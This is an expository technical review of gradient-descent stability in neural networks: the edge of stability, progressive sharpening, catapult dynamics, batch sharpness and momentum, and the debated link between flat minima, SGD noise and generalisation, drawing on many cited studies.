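If the curvature h is below 1/η, the weight approaches zero from one side. Between 1/η and 2/η, the factor 1 − ηh lies between 0 and −1, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it than before. Above 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each step overshoots and lands farther away. With η = 0.1, the limit 2/η is 20. A curvature of 19 gives a factor of −0.9, and the weight converges. A curvature of 21 gives −1.1, and after 100 updates the weight is about 14,000 times as far from the minimum as at the start.

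With many weights, the same calculation applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so the weights diverge if any eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. On a quadratic loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so the limit only determines which learning rates are usable. In a neural network, the curvature varies, so weights that diverge from one region can end up in another where the same learning rate is stable.

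### Training at the edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, tracked the sharpness of networks during full-batch training. They trained one fully connected network, with two hidden layers of 200 neurons each, on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At η = 0.01, its sharpness rose to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic calculation predicts, and the loss spiked about 215 updates later.

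The calculation also predicts that training would then diverge, but it did not. The sharpness stayed at 200 or just above, and the loss rose and fell from one update to the next but kept falling over long stretches. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability. They found it in fully connected and convolutional networks and in a transformer trained on text.

For many of these networks, the learning rate made almost no difference to the path until the sharpness reached 2/η. A run at η = 0.01 was in nearly the same place after 100 updates as a run at η = 0.02 after 50. Each run left the shared path when its sharpness reached 2/η for its own learning rate. Until then, the learning rate affects only how quickly a run moves along the path, and afterward it also affects which solution the run reaches.

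To test whether the limit was holding the sharpness down, Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through a run. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200, then switched to η = 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new limit of 300.

A small enough learning rate avoids the edge altogether, but training then takes far more updates. When gradient descent trained a VGG network on the full CIFAR-10 training set with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and more than 16,000 updates. At η = 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 updates.

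### Progressive sharpening

For most of training, moving in the direction that lowers the loss also raises the sharpness, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. Without this rise, there would be no edge of stability. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually drops again near the end of training, because the loss flattens out as the network's predictions become confident.

Nobody has a general explanation for progressive sharpening, but experiments show what it depends on. According to *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025), it is stronger with deeper networks, larger training sets and, under SGD, larger batches. The evidence on width is mixed. Cohen and colleagues found less sharpening on easy tasks.

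*A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) offers a possible cause in a small model whose inputs have two features, one useful but small in scale and the other large but irrelevant. The model needs large weights to use the small feature, and growing them raises the sharpness. The large feature works against this growth, because large weights also amplify its irrelevant signal. This is consistent with the finding about difficult tasks if fitting those tasks means relying on weaker features, but it is far from a theory of real networks.

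### How the oscillation lowers the sharpness

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) explains why training at the edge of stability does not diverge. Let S be the sharpness and x the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction. The displacement adds about ½Sx² to the loss. Where S varies, this extra loss has gradient ½x²∇S, so gradient descent also moves the weights towards lower sharpness. This effect comes from the cubic term in the loss, so a quadratic approximation, which treats S as constant, misses it. Noise pushes weights along a valley towards flatter minima by the same mechanism, but here the instability causes the displacement.

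Two quantities are enough to describe the result. Let y be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and let α = −∇L · ∇S, the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness. Then, approximately,

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(α − ½|∇S|²x²).

While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηα per update. Once the sharpness passes the limit, the oscillation grows. At η = 0.02, where the limit is 100, a sharpness of 101 makes x change sign and grow by 2% at every update, so the oscillation doubles in size every 35 updates. When x² exceeds 2α/|∇S|², the second equation makes the sharpness fall. The oscillation is still large when the sharpness drops back to the limit, so the sharpness keeps falling. Below the limit, the oscillation shrinks until progressive sharpening raises the sharpness again, and the cycle repeats. After a change of variables, these are the equations ecologists use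 to model predators and prey.

Over a full cycle, the pushes towards higher and lower sharpness cancel. Movement in other directions continues, so the loss keeps falling. Damian and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path it would follow if it could not enter regions with sharpness above 2/η. The conditions include continued progressive sharpening and only one unstable direction, but in real training several eigenvalues often reach the limit together.

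### Central flows

With several unstable directions, the oscillations interact and can become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following them in detail and model the average path instead. Averaged over the oscillations, x is zero but x² is not. If σ² is the average of x², the average path follows

dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S),

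where w is the list of all weights and one unit of t is one update. Training at the edge keeps the sharpness at 2/η, and only one value of σ² achieves that, namely 2α/|∇S|². The researchers call the resulting smooth path a central flow. Below the edge, σ² is zero and the equation reduces to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix replaces σ².

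They tested the flow on a vision transformer trained on part of CIFAR-10. The largest eigenvalue reached the limit after about 2,900 updates, and another reached it about 700 updates later. The central flow stayed close to the real weights throughout, while gradient flow drifted far away once the sharpness reached the limit. The central flow also predicted the average training loss and the size of the oscillations, even with three unstable directions. It did about as well on several other architectures.

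The derivation is informal, so the evidence for it comes from these comparisons. The flow became less accurate at very large learning rates and after large spikes in the loss. On some tasks it also predicted the size of the oscillations slightly wrong, and the error built up over time. Both the spikes and the errors in oscillation size were more common with cross-entropy than with squared error.

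In a central flow, doubling η doubles the speed of movement and halves the highest sharpness that the path can reach. An equation with only gradient flow and noise leaves out this limit. When the batch is the whole training set, the stochastic differential equation for SGD reduces to gradient flow, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot be accurate for all training settings. The penalty on squared gradients that Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived does not fix this. It brought gradient flow slightly closer to gradient descent below the edge of stability but failed at the edge.

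### A catapult in the two-weight model

Self-stabilisation describes a run that drifts up to the limit. A run can also start well above it, if the learning rate is high enough. The two-weight model with loss L = ½(uv − 1)² shows what happens then. Start at u = 4, v = 0.26, close to a minimum with a sharpness of about 16. With η = 0.1 the limit is 20, and gradient descent settles at a nearby minimum with a sharpness of 16.06. With η = 0.2 the limit is 10:

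| Update | u | v | Loss | u² + v² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.26 | 0.0008 | 16.07 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 16.26 |
| 5 | 3.91 | −0.27 | 2.14 | 15.36 |
| 6 | 3.80 | 1.35 | 8.43 | 16.22 |
| 7 | 2.69 | −1.77 | 16.7 | 10.39 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 1.33 | 0.010 | 2.20 |
| End | 0.73 | 1.38 | 0 | 2.42 |

At first, each update multiplies the error uv − 1 by about 1 − 0.2 × 16.07 = −2.2, so v swings back and forth across the valley while u hardly moves. By the sixth update, the error is above 4 and u starts to shrink quickly. The loss peaks at about 17 after the seventh update and drops sharply at the eighth. The run then converges to a minimum with a sharpness of 2.42, less than a sixth of its starting value.

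The end point is so flat because training shrinks the magnitude of the imbalance u² − v². Each update multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²r², where r is the error. The three updates from the fifth to the eighth multiply it by 0.83, 0.33 and −0.33, which takes it from 15.2 to −1.4.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, call this the catapult effect. They analysed a wide version of the same model, with many neurons in its hidden layer and a target of 0 in the simplest case. Write f for the output, n for the number of hidden neurons and λ for the curvature. One update changes λ by exactly

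(ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

This is negative when η is below 4/λ, so a growing output lowers the curvature until the learning rate is stable again. Above 4/λ, a growing output raises the curvature and training diverges. Catapults therefore occur at learning rates between 2/λ and 4/λ, where λ is the curvature at the start. For u = 4 and v = 0.26, this range is about 0.12 to 0.25.

Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same three outcomes in deeper networks trained with squared error: ordinary convergence, a catapult and divergence. With ReLU activations, training diverged above a learning rate nearer 12/λ than 4/λ. Catapults usually happened within the first 100 updates. The team trained these networks with SGD, but their theory does not depend on noise.

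The exact end point is sensitive to the starting point. From u = 4, v = 0.24, a run at η = 0.2 ends at a sharpness of about 2.06 with both weights negative. The network computes the same function at all these end points.

The two-weight model also never returns to the edge of stability. Gradient flow leaves u² − v² unchanged, and once the weights are on the curve of minima, nothing raises the sharpness again. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that the sharpness of simple models such as matrix factorisation often ends well below 2/η, whereas that of neural networks tends to end just below it. They construct a simple function whose sharpness also ends just below 2/η. Progressive sharpening is a likely reason for the difference between simple models and networks, since it raises a network's sharpness back to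 the limit after each drop.

### What settles at 2/η when the batches are small

In SGD, the sharpness of the full loss usually levels off below 2/η or does not level off at all. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, looked for another measure of curvature that does settle at 2/η. Each update follows the gradient g of one batch, and its immediate effect on that batch depends on the batch's own Hessian H. They define batch sharpness as

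E[gᵀHg] / E[|g|²],

where E is the average over batches. If each batch's loss is roughly quadratic, an update changes it by −η|g|² + ½η²gᵀHg. Batch sharpness above 2/η therefore means that the average update raises the loss on the very batch that produced it.

The two-weight model shows how batch sharpness differs from ordinary sharpness. If the inputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and the targets equal the inputs, the batch sharpness near the curve of minima is (1 + 4/B)(u² + v²). At η = 0.1, it reaches the limit of 2/η = 20 when the ordinary sharpness is 14.3 for batches of ten, and only 4 for batches of one. SGD's average squared distance from the minimum starts to grow at higher ordinary sharpness, 16.7 for batches of ten and 6.7 for batches of one. An update can therefore raise the loss on its own batch and still, on average, bring the weights closer to the minimum. So this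 model does not explain why training should settle at a batch sharpness of 2/η, and the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and hovered there at every batch size. The full-batch sharpness levelled off at the same time but at a lower value, which was lower still for smaller batches.

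Gradient noise makes the weights oscillate even in a very flat bowl, so oscillation alone would not prove that SGD is at a stability limit. The researchers therefore changed the learning rate and batch size partway through training. If they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size after batch sharpness had reached 2/η, the loss shot up in a catapult and batch sharpness then returned to the limit. Before that point, the same changes only made the oscillations larger. Lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch started a new phase of progressive sharpening. Full-batch sharpness gives no reason to expect a catapult when the batch gets smaller, because it was below 2/η and changing the batch size does not move that limit.

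These experiments also showed that full-batch sharpness depends on the history of the run, not just its final settings. After a cut in the learning rate, sharpness rose but levelled off lower than in a run that had used the smaller learning rate from the start.

### Why full-batch sharpness stays lower

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, extend the theory of self-stabilisation to explain the lower plateau. To cancel progressive sharpening, the average of x² has to equal 2α/|∇S|², where x is again the displacement along the sharpest direction. Without noise, only instability can keep the oscillation that large. With noise, each update adds η²σ²/B to x², where σ² is now the variance of single-example gradients along the sharpest direction. The oscillation would then be too large at a sharpness of 2/η, so the balance point moves below the limit, where the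 curvature damps x. The sharpness settles at about

2/η − (η/B) × |∇S|²σ²/(4α).

With the other quantities fixed, the gap below 2/η is proportional to the temperature T = η/B. The gap disappears in full-batch training, where there is no noise. Liao and colleagues report that the formula matched the measured gaps in three kinds of network on CIFAR-10.

The formula can only be an approximation for weak noise, since it gives a negative sharpness for very small batches. It also does not imply a simple dependence on batch size. Andreyev and Beneventano plotted the gap against B and found no power law. The formula is compatible with this finding if α, σ² and |∇S| also change with batch size, which is likely because different batch sizes lead training along different paths.

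Another experiment by Andreyev and Beneventano is harder to explain. They added artificial noise to full-batch gradient descent and compared it with SGD at a batch size of 16. Randomly reweighting the training examples, which makes the curvature vary from step to step as sampling batches does, kept the full-batch sharpness well below 2/η. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient did not, whether the noise was equal in all directions or matched the variance of SGD's noise for each weight. But Liao and colleagues' gap depends only on noise along the sharpest direction, and both kinds of Gaussian noise may have too little of it there. The experiment does show that the total amount of noise is a poor predictor of where sharpness settles.

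### Momentum and other optimisers

Momentum raises the level at which batch sharpness settles when batches are large and lowers it when they are small. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found that this level is about 2(1 + β)/η for large batches and 2(1 − β)/η for small ones, where β is the momentum coefficient, the fraction of the previous step that carries over. With η = 0.005 and β = 0.9, these formulas give 760 and 40, compared with 400 for both batch sizes without momentum.

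At the edge of stability, the gradient along the sharpest direction changes sign at every update, so momentum adds contributions of alternating sign: g − βg + β²g − … = g/(1 + β). The effective learning rate for the oscillation is therefore η/(1 + β), which raises the sharpness limit to the large-batch value, 2(1 + β)/η. Random errors from small batches do not alternate, and each one keeps pushing the weights in the same direction for many updates, for a total of 1/(1 − β) times its initial effect. Andreyev and colleagues show that when noise dominates, stability depends on the effective learning rate η/(1 − β), which gives the lower plateau.

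Their image classifiers, trained on 8,000 examples, reached the small-batch plateau at batch sizes up to about 16. The transition to the large-batch value is broad, and they say much of the usual training on CIFAR-10 falls within it. In one comparison with batches of four, a run with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 settled at about the same sharpness as a run with η = 0.01 and no momentum. The two runs took different paths, so runs with the same sharpness limit are not necessarily equivalent.

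In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) extend the comparison to ten optimisers, including several with more complicated forms of momentum. They treat each optimiser as a filter and measure how much it amplifies steady and oscillating gradients. Ordinary momentum with β = 0.9 amplifies a steady gradient tenfold and shrinks an alternating one to 1/1.9 of its size. Their earlier paper, *The Road Taken* (2026), derived the sharpness limit for full-batch training from the optimiser's response to oscillating gradients.

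In the new experiments they trained three architectures on CIFAR-10 with batches of 4,096, at learning rates from 0.0000001 to as high as 7. They multiplied each learning rate by how much the optimiser amplifies a steady gradient. On this scale, runs with different optimisers had nearly the same final sharpness and loss until they approached the edge, although the curves differed between architectures. As the learning rate rose, the final sharpness first fell, then increased, and finally became inversely proportional to the learning rate, with a constant of proportionality that depended on the optimiser but not the architecture.

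This supports the view that progressive sharpening comes from the network and its task, while the optimiser determines where it stops. The fall in sharpness at the smallest learning rates probably reflects early training more than selection. Every run lasted 200,000 updates, so plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.0000001 covered a total training time of only 0.02. All the runs used the same large batch size, so they can't show how noise moves the limit.

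Adam is a harder case because it rescales every weight's gradient, so its stability depends on a preconditioned Hessian that accounts for the rescaling. For full-batch Adam with the usual β₁ = 0.9, the limit on preconditioned sharpness is 38/η. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that when a ResNet was trained by Adam with batches of 1,000, its preconditioned sharpness levelled off at 16% to 27% of this limit. The plateau was still proportional to 1/η, as expected at the edge of stability, and the batch version of the measure settled lower, at 3/η to 4/η. The experiments do not establish the stability limit for Adam with small batches. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the continuous-time theory of Adam at the edge as underdeveloped even for full batches.

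### Equal temperature, different limits

The learning rate and batch size thus affect the limit on sharpness through two channels. Long steps overshoot even without noise, and noise lowers the limit further by an amount that depends on η/B. For the two-weight model with inputs that follow a bell curve, the stability condition for SGD puts the highest stable sharpness, in terms of the temperature T = η/B, at

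2/(η + 2T).

At T = 0.1, the sharpness limit is 6.7 for η = 0.1 with batches of one, 5 for η = 0.2 with batches of two, and 3.3 for η = 0.4 with batches of four. A minimum with a sharpness of 6 is stable only in the first case. Following the linear scaling rule would therefore change which minima training can reach, even though the temperature stays the same.

The formula also shows when temperature alone nearly determines the limit. For very small learning rates at a fixed temperature, 2T dominates the denominator and the limit is close to 1/T. For large batches, η dominates and the limit is close to 2/η. This model cannot reach the small-learning-rate extreme at a fixed T because the batch size cannot go below one, but networks whose curvature varies more between examples can come closer to it.

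A language model shows both extremes. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 150 million weights using Adam and batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 text sequences, with the best learning rate for each batch size. At several points in training, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation and froze Adam's rescaling of the gradients. They then continued training with the learning rate and batch size each multiplied by factors from ¼ to 4, and recorded which combinations diverged. Raising the learning rate increases both step length and noise, so changing it alone could not have shown which caused the divergence.

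With small and medium batches, training ran close to a limit set mainly by noise, where a smaller batch could cause divergence, but with the largest batches it ran close to the limit set by step length. The test was somewhat artificial. The researchers had to remove the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature, because otherwise nearly every setting diverged after a single spike, and the quadratic approximation predicted the real loss well only late in training. Even so, the result suggests that changing the batch size at constant temperature can replace one limit with the other, and so change which solutions are stable.

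## Do flatter minima or noisier runs do better on new data?

A common explanation for the success of small batches and large learning rates is that noise leads training to flat minima, and that networks at flat minima generalise (do well on new data). These are separate claims, because noise could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to flatness, and flat minima could generalise well even if training can find them without noise. Researchers have found many exceptions to the claim that flat minima generalise. Noise does improve accuracy in some experiments, but other changes to training can replace it.

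### Why flatness might help

The oldest argument that flat minima do better on new data is based on description length. Hinton and van Camp applied the minimum description length principle to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993). Under this principle, the best model minimises the total number of bits needed to describe the model and its errors. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber pointed out in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) that weights at a flat minimum need less precision. If a weight can move by 0.16 instead of 0.01 without spoiling the fit, its description is four bits shorter.

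An algorithm built to search for flat minima was compared with ordinary training ten times on 200 noisy points, where the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ordinary training ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that rate, and the new algorithm ended 0 to 0.25 points above it. But the algorithm also switched off all but one of the hidden neurons, so the smaller network may explain the improvement.

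A second argument uses Bayesian evidence, the probability that a model gives to the data when averaged over all settings of its weights. Smith and Le approximate the evidence from one minimum as

exp(−C − ½ Σ ln(hᵢ/λ)),

where C is the loss summed over the training set plus a penalty on large weights, hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian of C, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The sum measures how small a fraction of the plausible weights fits the data. Quadrupling the curvature in ten directions costs ½ × 10 × ln 4 ≈ 6.9. With 50,000 examples, a minimum whose average loss is just 0.00014 lower would make up for this, although differences across millions of directions can add up to much more.

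Smith and Le trained a linear classifier on 800 images of zeros and ones and found that the evidence and the test loss were best at the same penalty strength. This result supports using the evidence, but it doesn't test whether flat minima do better on new data than sharp ones, because a linear classifier's loss has no sharp minima to avoid.

The third argument is that flat minima are more robust to changes in the data. New data have a slightly different loss surface from the training data. If the surface shifts sideways by a distance d, the loss at a minimum with curvature h rises by ½hd², so it rises more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

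This assumes that the shift is equally large at both minima, which is false in the two-weight model with output uvx. Suppose the correct output for input 1 changes from 1 to 1 + δ in the new data. The valley of minima moves from uv = 1 to uv = 1 + δ, a distance of about δ/√(u² + v²). The sharpness is u² + v², so the valley moves less where it is sharper. The loss rises by ½δ² at every point on the original valley, because all these points compute the same function.

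### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that the same difficulty affects ReLU networks in general. Multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the function unchanged, but it divides the first layer's curvature by α² and multiplies the second layer's by α². Any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can therefore be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. The volume of the surrounding low-loss region can't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones either, because it is infinite for every minimum.

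So flatness is not necessary for good performance, but sharpness may still be informative about the minima that training normally reaches. There is also a limit to how flat rescaling can make a bad network, although it can make a good one arbitrarily sharp. In the two-weight model, rescaling cannot reduce the sharpness of a network with uv = p below 2|p|.

Smith and Le replied that rescaling the weights does not change the evidence, because the penalty is rescaled as well and the two effects cancel in the ratio hᵢ/λ. They added in a footnote that other changes of coordinates can alter their approximate formula, though not the evidence.

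Another reply is to measure adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight change in proportion to its size. In the two-weight model, raising both weights by 10% increases their product from 1 to 1.21 and the loss to 0.022, both at u = v = 1 and at u = 4, v = 0.25. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that the main rescalings in modern image classifiers also leave adaptive sharpness unchanged. The box that Keskar and colleagues searched around each minimum only partly had this property.

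Adaptive sharpness still depends on a classifier's confidence. Once the classifier labels every training example correctly, multiplying its outputs by a constant greater than one lowers the cross-entropy loss and flattens it without changing any predicted labels. Some versions of the measure therefore normalise the outputs first.

### Does adaptive sharpness predict test error?

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. They used a rank correlation that is 1 if the sharper of two models always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower error. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was near zero or negative. Among 50 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies, it never exceeded 0.04, even on the unusual sentence pairs where the copies differ greatly in accuracy.

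Results for smaller networks were more mixed. The researchers trained 200 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among networks trained with the same kinds of image distortion, flatter ones did clearly better. Across all the networks kept, the correlation was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the measure normalised the outputs.

Sharpness correlated more reliably with the learning rate than with test error. Larger learning rates led to flatter minima. They often help when a network starts from random weights, but they can damage useful features when it has already been trained. One comparison used 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, that other researchers had fine-tuned on ImageNet. The versions fine-tuned with larger learning rates were flatter but did worse on sketches and other unusual images. The learning rate could therefore produce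 a positive or negative correlation between flatness and accuracy even if flatness itself had no effect.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also give the example of a linear model whose coefficients are products uᵢvᵢ. In this model, a suitably scaled average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the worst-case sharpness equals the largest of them. The first measure favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients and the second favours evenly spread ones, so which measure predicts test error depends on which kind of solution is correct. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization, but a correlation alone would not show that flatness is the cause.

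### The flattest networks can fail

Rescaling shows only that sharp networks can do well on new data. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked whether the flattest networks that fit the training data always do well on new data, measuring flatness by the trace of the Hessian. In their task, each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct label is the product of the first two entries.

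For a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), they proved that all the flattest solutions generalise, given enough examples. This is no longer true when the first layer has biases. One of the flattest solutions is then correct on all inputs. In another, each training example has its own neuron, which responds to no other training example, and the network fails on every input outside the training set.

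Wen and colleagues then trained such networks with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which takes the gradient at a nearby point with higher loss to steer training away from sharp regions. SAM failed to generalise in the network with biases, but it found a solution that generalised in a network with a simplified form of layer normalisation. The second network also has equally flat solutions that memorise the data, so flatness alone cannot explain why SAM found one that generalised.

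Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that flat minima can generalise poorly even when the loss is convex and smooth. They used a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the training loss to be exactly zero everywhere within some distance of the minimum. They constructed a problem in which one such minimum has a high expected loss on new data, however large the training set, while a sharp minimum generalises as well as possible. For example, if an input feature is zero in every training example, the training loss doesn't depend on that feature's weight, so a flat minimum can have any value for it, including one that makes predictions badly wrong when the feature is nonzero in new data.

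Training methods designed to find flat minima can fail in the same setting. Schliserman and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the worst loss in a neighbourhood can converge to a flat minimum that generalises poorly. SAM, which approximates this method with less computation, can converge to a sharp minimum that also generalises poorly. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally in this setting with a suitable learning rate. These are worst-case constructions, so they rule out a general guarantee but give little evidence of how often flat minima generalise poorly in practice.

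### Sharper networks that do better

Trained image classifiers provide less artificial exceptions. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares networks trained with and without weight decay, data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and SAM. Its two sharpness measures do not change under certain rescalings of whole layers. The regularised networks often had sharper minima, yet better accuracy, more reliable confidence estimates and more resistance to corrupted images. Among the unregularised networks, flatter ones had a smaller gap between training and test performance. As in the ResNet experiment, a relationship within one group did not hold across groups.

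Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. In a simpler task, they moved the two classes closer together, so the boundary between them had to be more exact. The networks still generalised perfectly, but their minima became sharper. Differences in training loss may also explain part of the image-classifier result, because regularisation often stops networks from fitting the training data so closely that the cross-entropy loss flattens out.

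The amount of training data has a similar effect. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 images of digits and estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each solution. They moved the weights in 500 random directions, scaled to the size of the weights in each layer, and recorded how far they could go before the loss exceeded 0.1. This local estimate is finite even though the full low-loss region has infinite volume.

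On the loss surface of a small training set, the network trained on that set sat in a minimum with a much larger volume than those of networks trained on more data. It also did far worse on new images, with accuracy of 67.5% after training on 60 images and 97.7% after training on 60,000. The better solutions exist on the small set's loss surface, but they are sharp there and training does not find them. Adding data shrinks the volumes of poor solutions faster than those of good ones, so the good ones become relatively larger.

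Most sharp minima still generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added mislabelled images to the training set, the solutions had even smaller volumes and did badly on new data. With the training set held fixed, smaller batches and SAM both gave larger volumes and better accuracy, in agreement with Keskar and colleagues. It can therefore make sense to prefer flatter minima when choosing between optimisers on one dataset, even though flatness is a poor guide for comparing networks trained on different amounts of data.

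### Noise with the number of updates held fixed

Early comparisons of batch sizes usually gave small batches more updates. In *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Elsen and De (2020) removed this advantage by training a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 9,765 updates at every batch size. They searched for the learning rate with the best test accuracy at each batch size.

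| Batch size | Passes through the data | Final training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 50 | 0.232 | 93.5% |
| 2,048 | 400 | 0.058 | 94.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,600 | 0.017 | 94.6% |
| 16,384 | 3,200 | 0.019 | 92.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,400 | 0.039 | 89.9% |

The largest batches reached a lower training loss than batches of 2,048 but did worse on the test images, so slow progress in training cannot explain the gap. The extra passes through the data do not seem to explain it either, because batches of 16,384 did no better with fewer updates. The best batch size was not the smallest, though, and with only 50 passes, batches of 256 left the training loss high.

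This is strong evidence that very large batches can hurt accuracy, but the temperature η/B does not explain the whole pattern. The best run with batches of 16,384 had four times the momentum-adjusted temperature of the best run with batches of 8,192, yet its accuracy was two points lower.

In a second experiment, Smith, Elsen and De fixed the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training from 50 to 6,400 epochs. As training got longer, the learning rate that minimised training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the rate that maximised test accuracy fell only by a factor of two. When they tuned the initial and final learning rates separately, the best initial rate for test accuracy stayed constant beyond 400 epochs, while the best final rate kept falling. They conclude that noise helps mainly early in training. Because the batch size was fixed, a benefit from large steps rather than noise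 would produce the same results.

### Matching SGD without noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tried to match SGD with full-batch gradient descent. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and added changes one at a time:

| Method | Updates | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
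| Longer training, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also limiting the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Also a gradient penalty and doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer and more stable training recovered more than 18 of the 20 missing percentage points, before any attempt to imitate the effect of noise. The gradient penalty, which Smith, Dherin and colleagues derived for SGD, penalizes large gradients on small batches. Doubling the learning rate helped only in combination with this penalty. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already has much the same effect.

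These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. Geiping and colleagues removed this last source of randomness by creating ten fixed, altered copies of each image before training. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images.

Random noise is therefore unnecessary for high accuracy on this task. But the full-batch method still relies partly on small batches, because it computes the penalty on fixed blocks of 32 images. The penalty is an explicit term in the loss that replaces the indirect effect of small batches. The large-batch runs of Smith, Elsen and De had no such term, so their results are compatible with this one. Simply adding random noise to the full-batch gradient was not an adequate substitute. In the original 300-epoch setup, two simple kinds of noise gave accuracies of 61% and 79%.

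### Noise can help or hurt

Sclocchi, Geiger and Wyart (2023), in *Dissecting the Effects of SGD Noise in Distinct Regimes of Deep Learning*, found that the effect of noise depends on how training starts. They multiplied the network's output by a constant α. When α is large, tiny weight changes are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves almost like a linear model with fixed features, which is called lazy training. When α is small, the weights have to move further and the network learns new features. Every run continued until the training loss was exactly zero, so no run stopped early for lack of updates.

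With small α, test error was lowest at a fairly high temperature, a fixed fraction of the highest at which training converged. With large α, the results depended on the task. A fully connected network classifying digits as odd or even did slightly worse as the temperature rose, then did best near the highest stable value. With 1,024 training images, a convolutional network separating animals from other objects did worse throughout as the temperature rose, but with more images a high temperature began to help.

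Sclocchi and colleagues explain the improvement by how far the weights move. As in Sclocchi and Wyart's perceptron, noise makes the weights grow more before the network fits every training example, and enough noise takes the network out of the lazy regime. In that regime, the temperature needed to do this falls roughly as the inverse square root of the training-set size, so using four times as many images roughly halves it. But adding noise is not equivalent to lowering α, since in the convolutional network with 1,024 images, raising the temperature increased the error while lowering α reduced it.

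### Separating cause from correlation

Rescaling the layers of a trained ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes, so its test accuracy stays the same. Sharpness can therefore affect accuracy only during training, by influencing which function the network learns. To test whether it does, an experiment would have to push training towards or away from flat minima while holding the learning rate, batch size and final training loss fixed. The push should also have the same effect on two networks that compute the same function but differ in sharpness. Otherwise, its effect depends on how the weights represent the function.

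The BERT copies come close on the first requirement, since only the random seed differed between them, but nobody changed their sharpness on purpose.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) aims for flatter minima, but studies disagree on whether it finds them. Fan and colleagues found flatter solutions after SAM, while Mason-Williams and colleagues often found sharper ones, and accuracy improved in both studies. Geiping and colleagues added a gradient penalty without changing the learning rate, batch size or number of updates, and accuracy rose from 93.85% to 94.70%. The loss around the solution also looked flatter, but the penalty acts on gradients and may improve accuracy in other ways.

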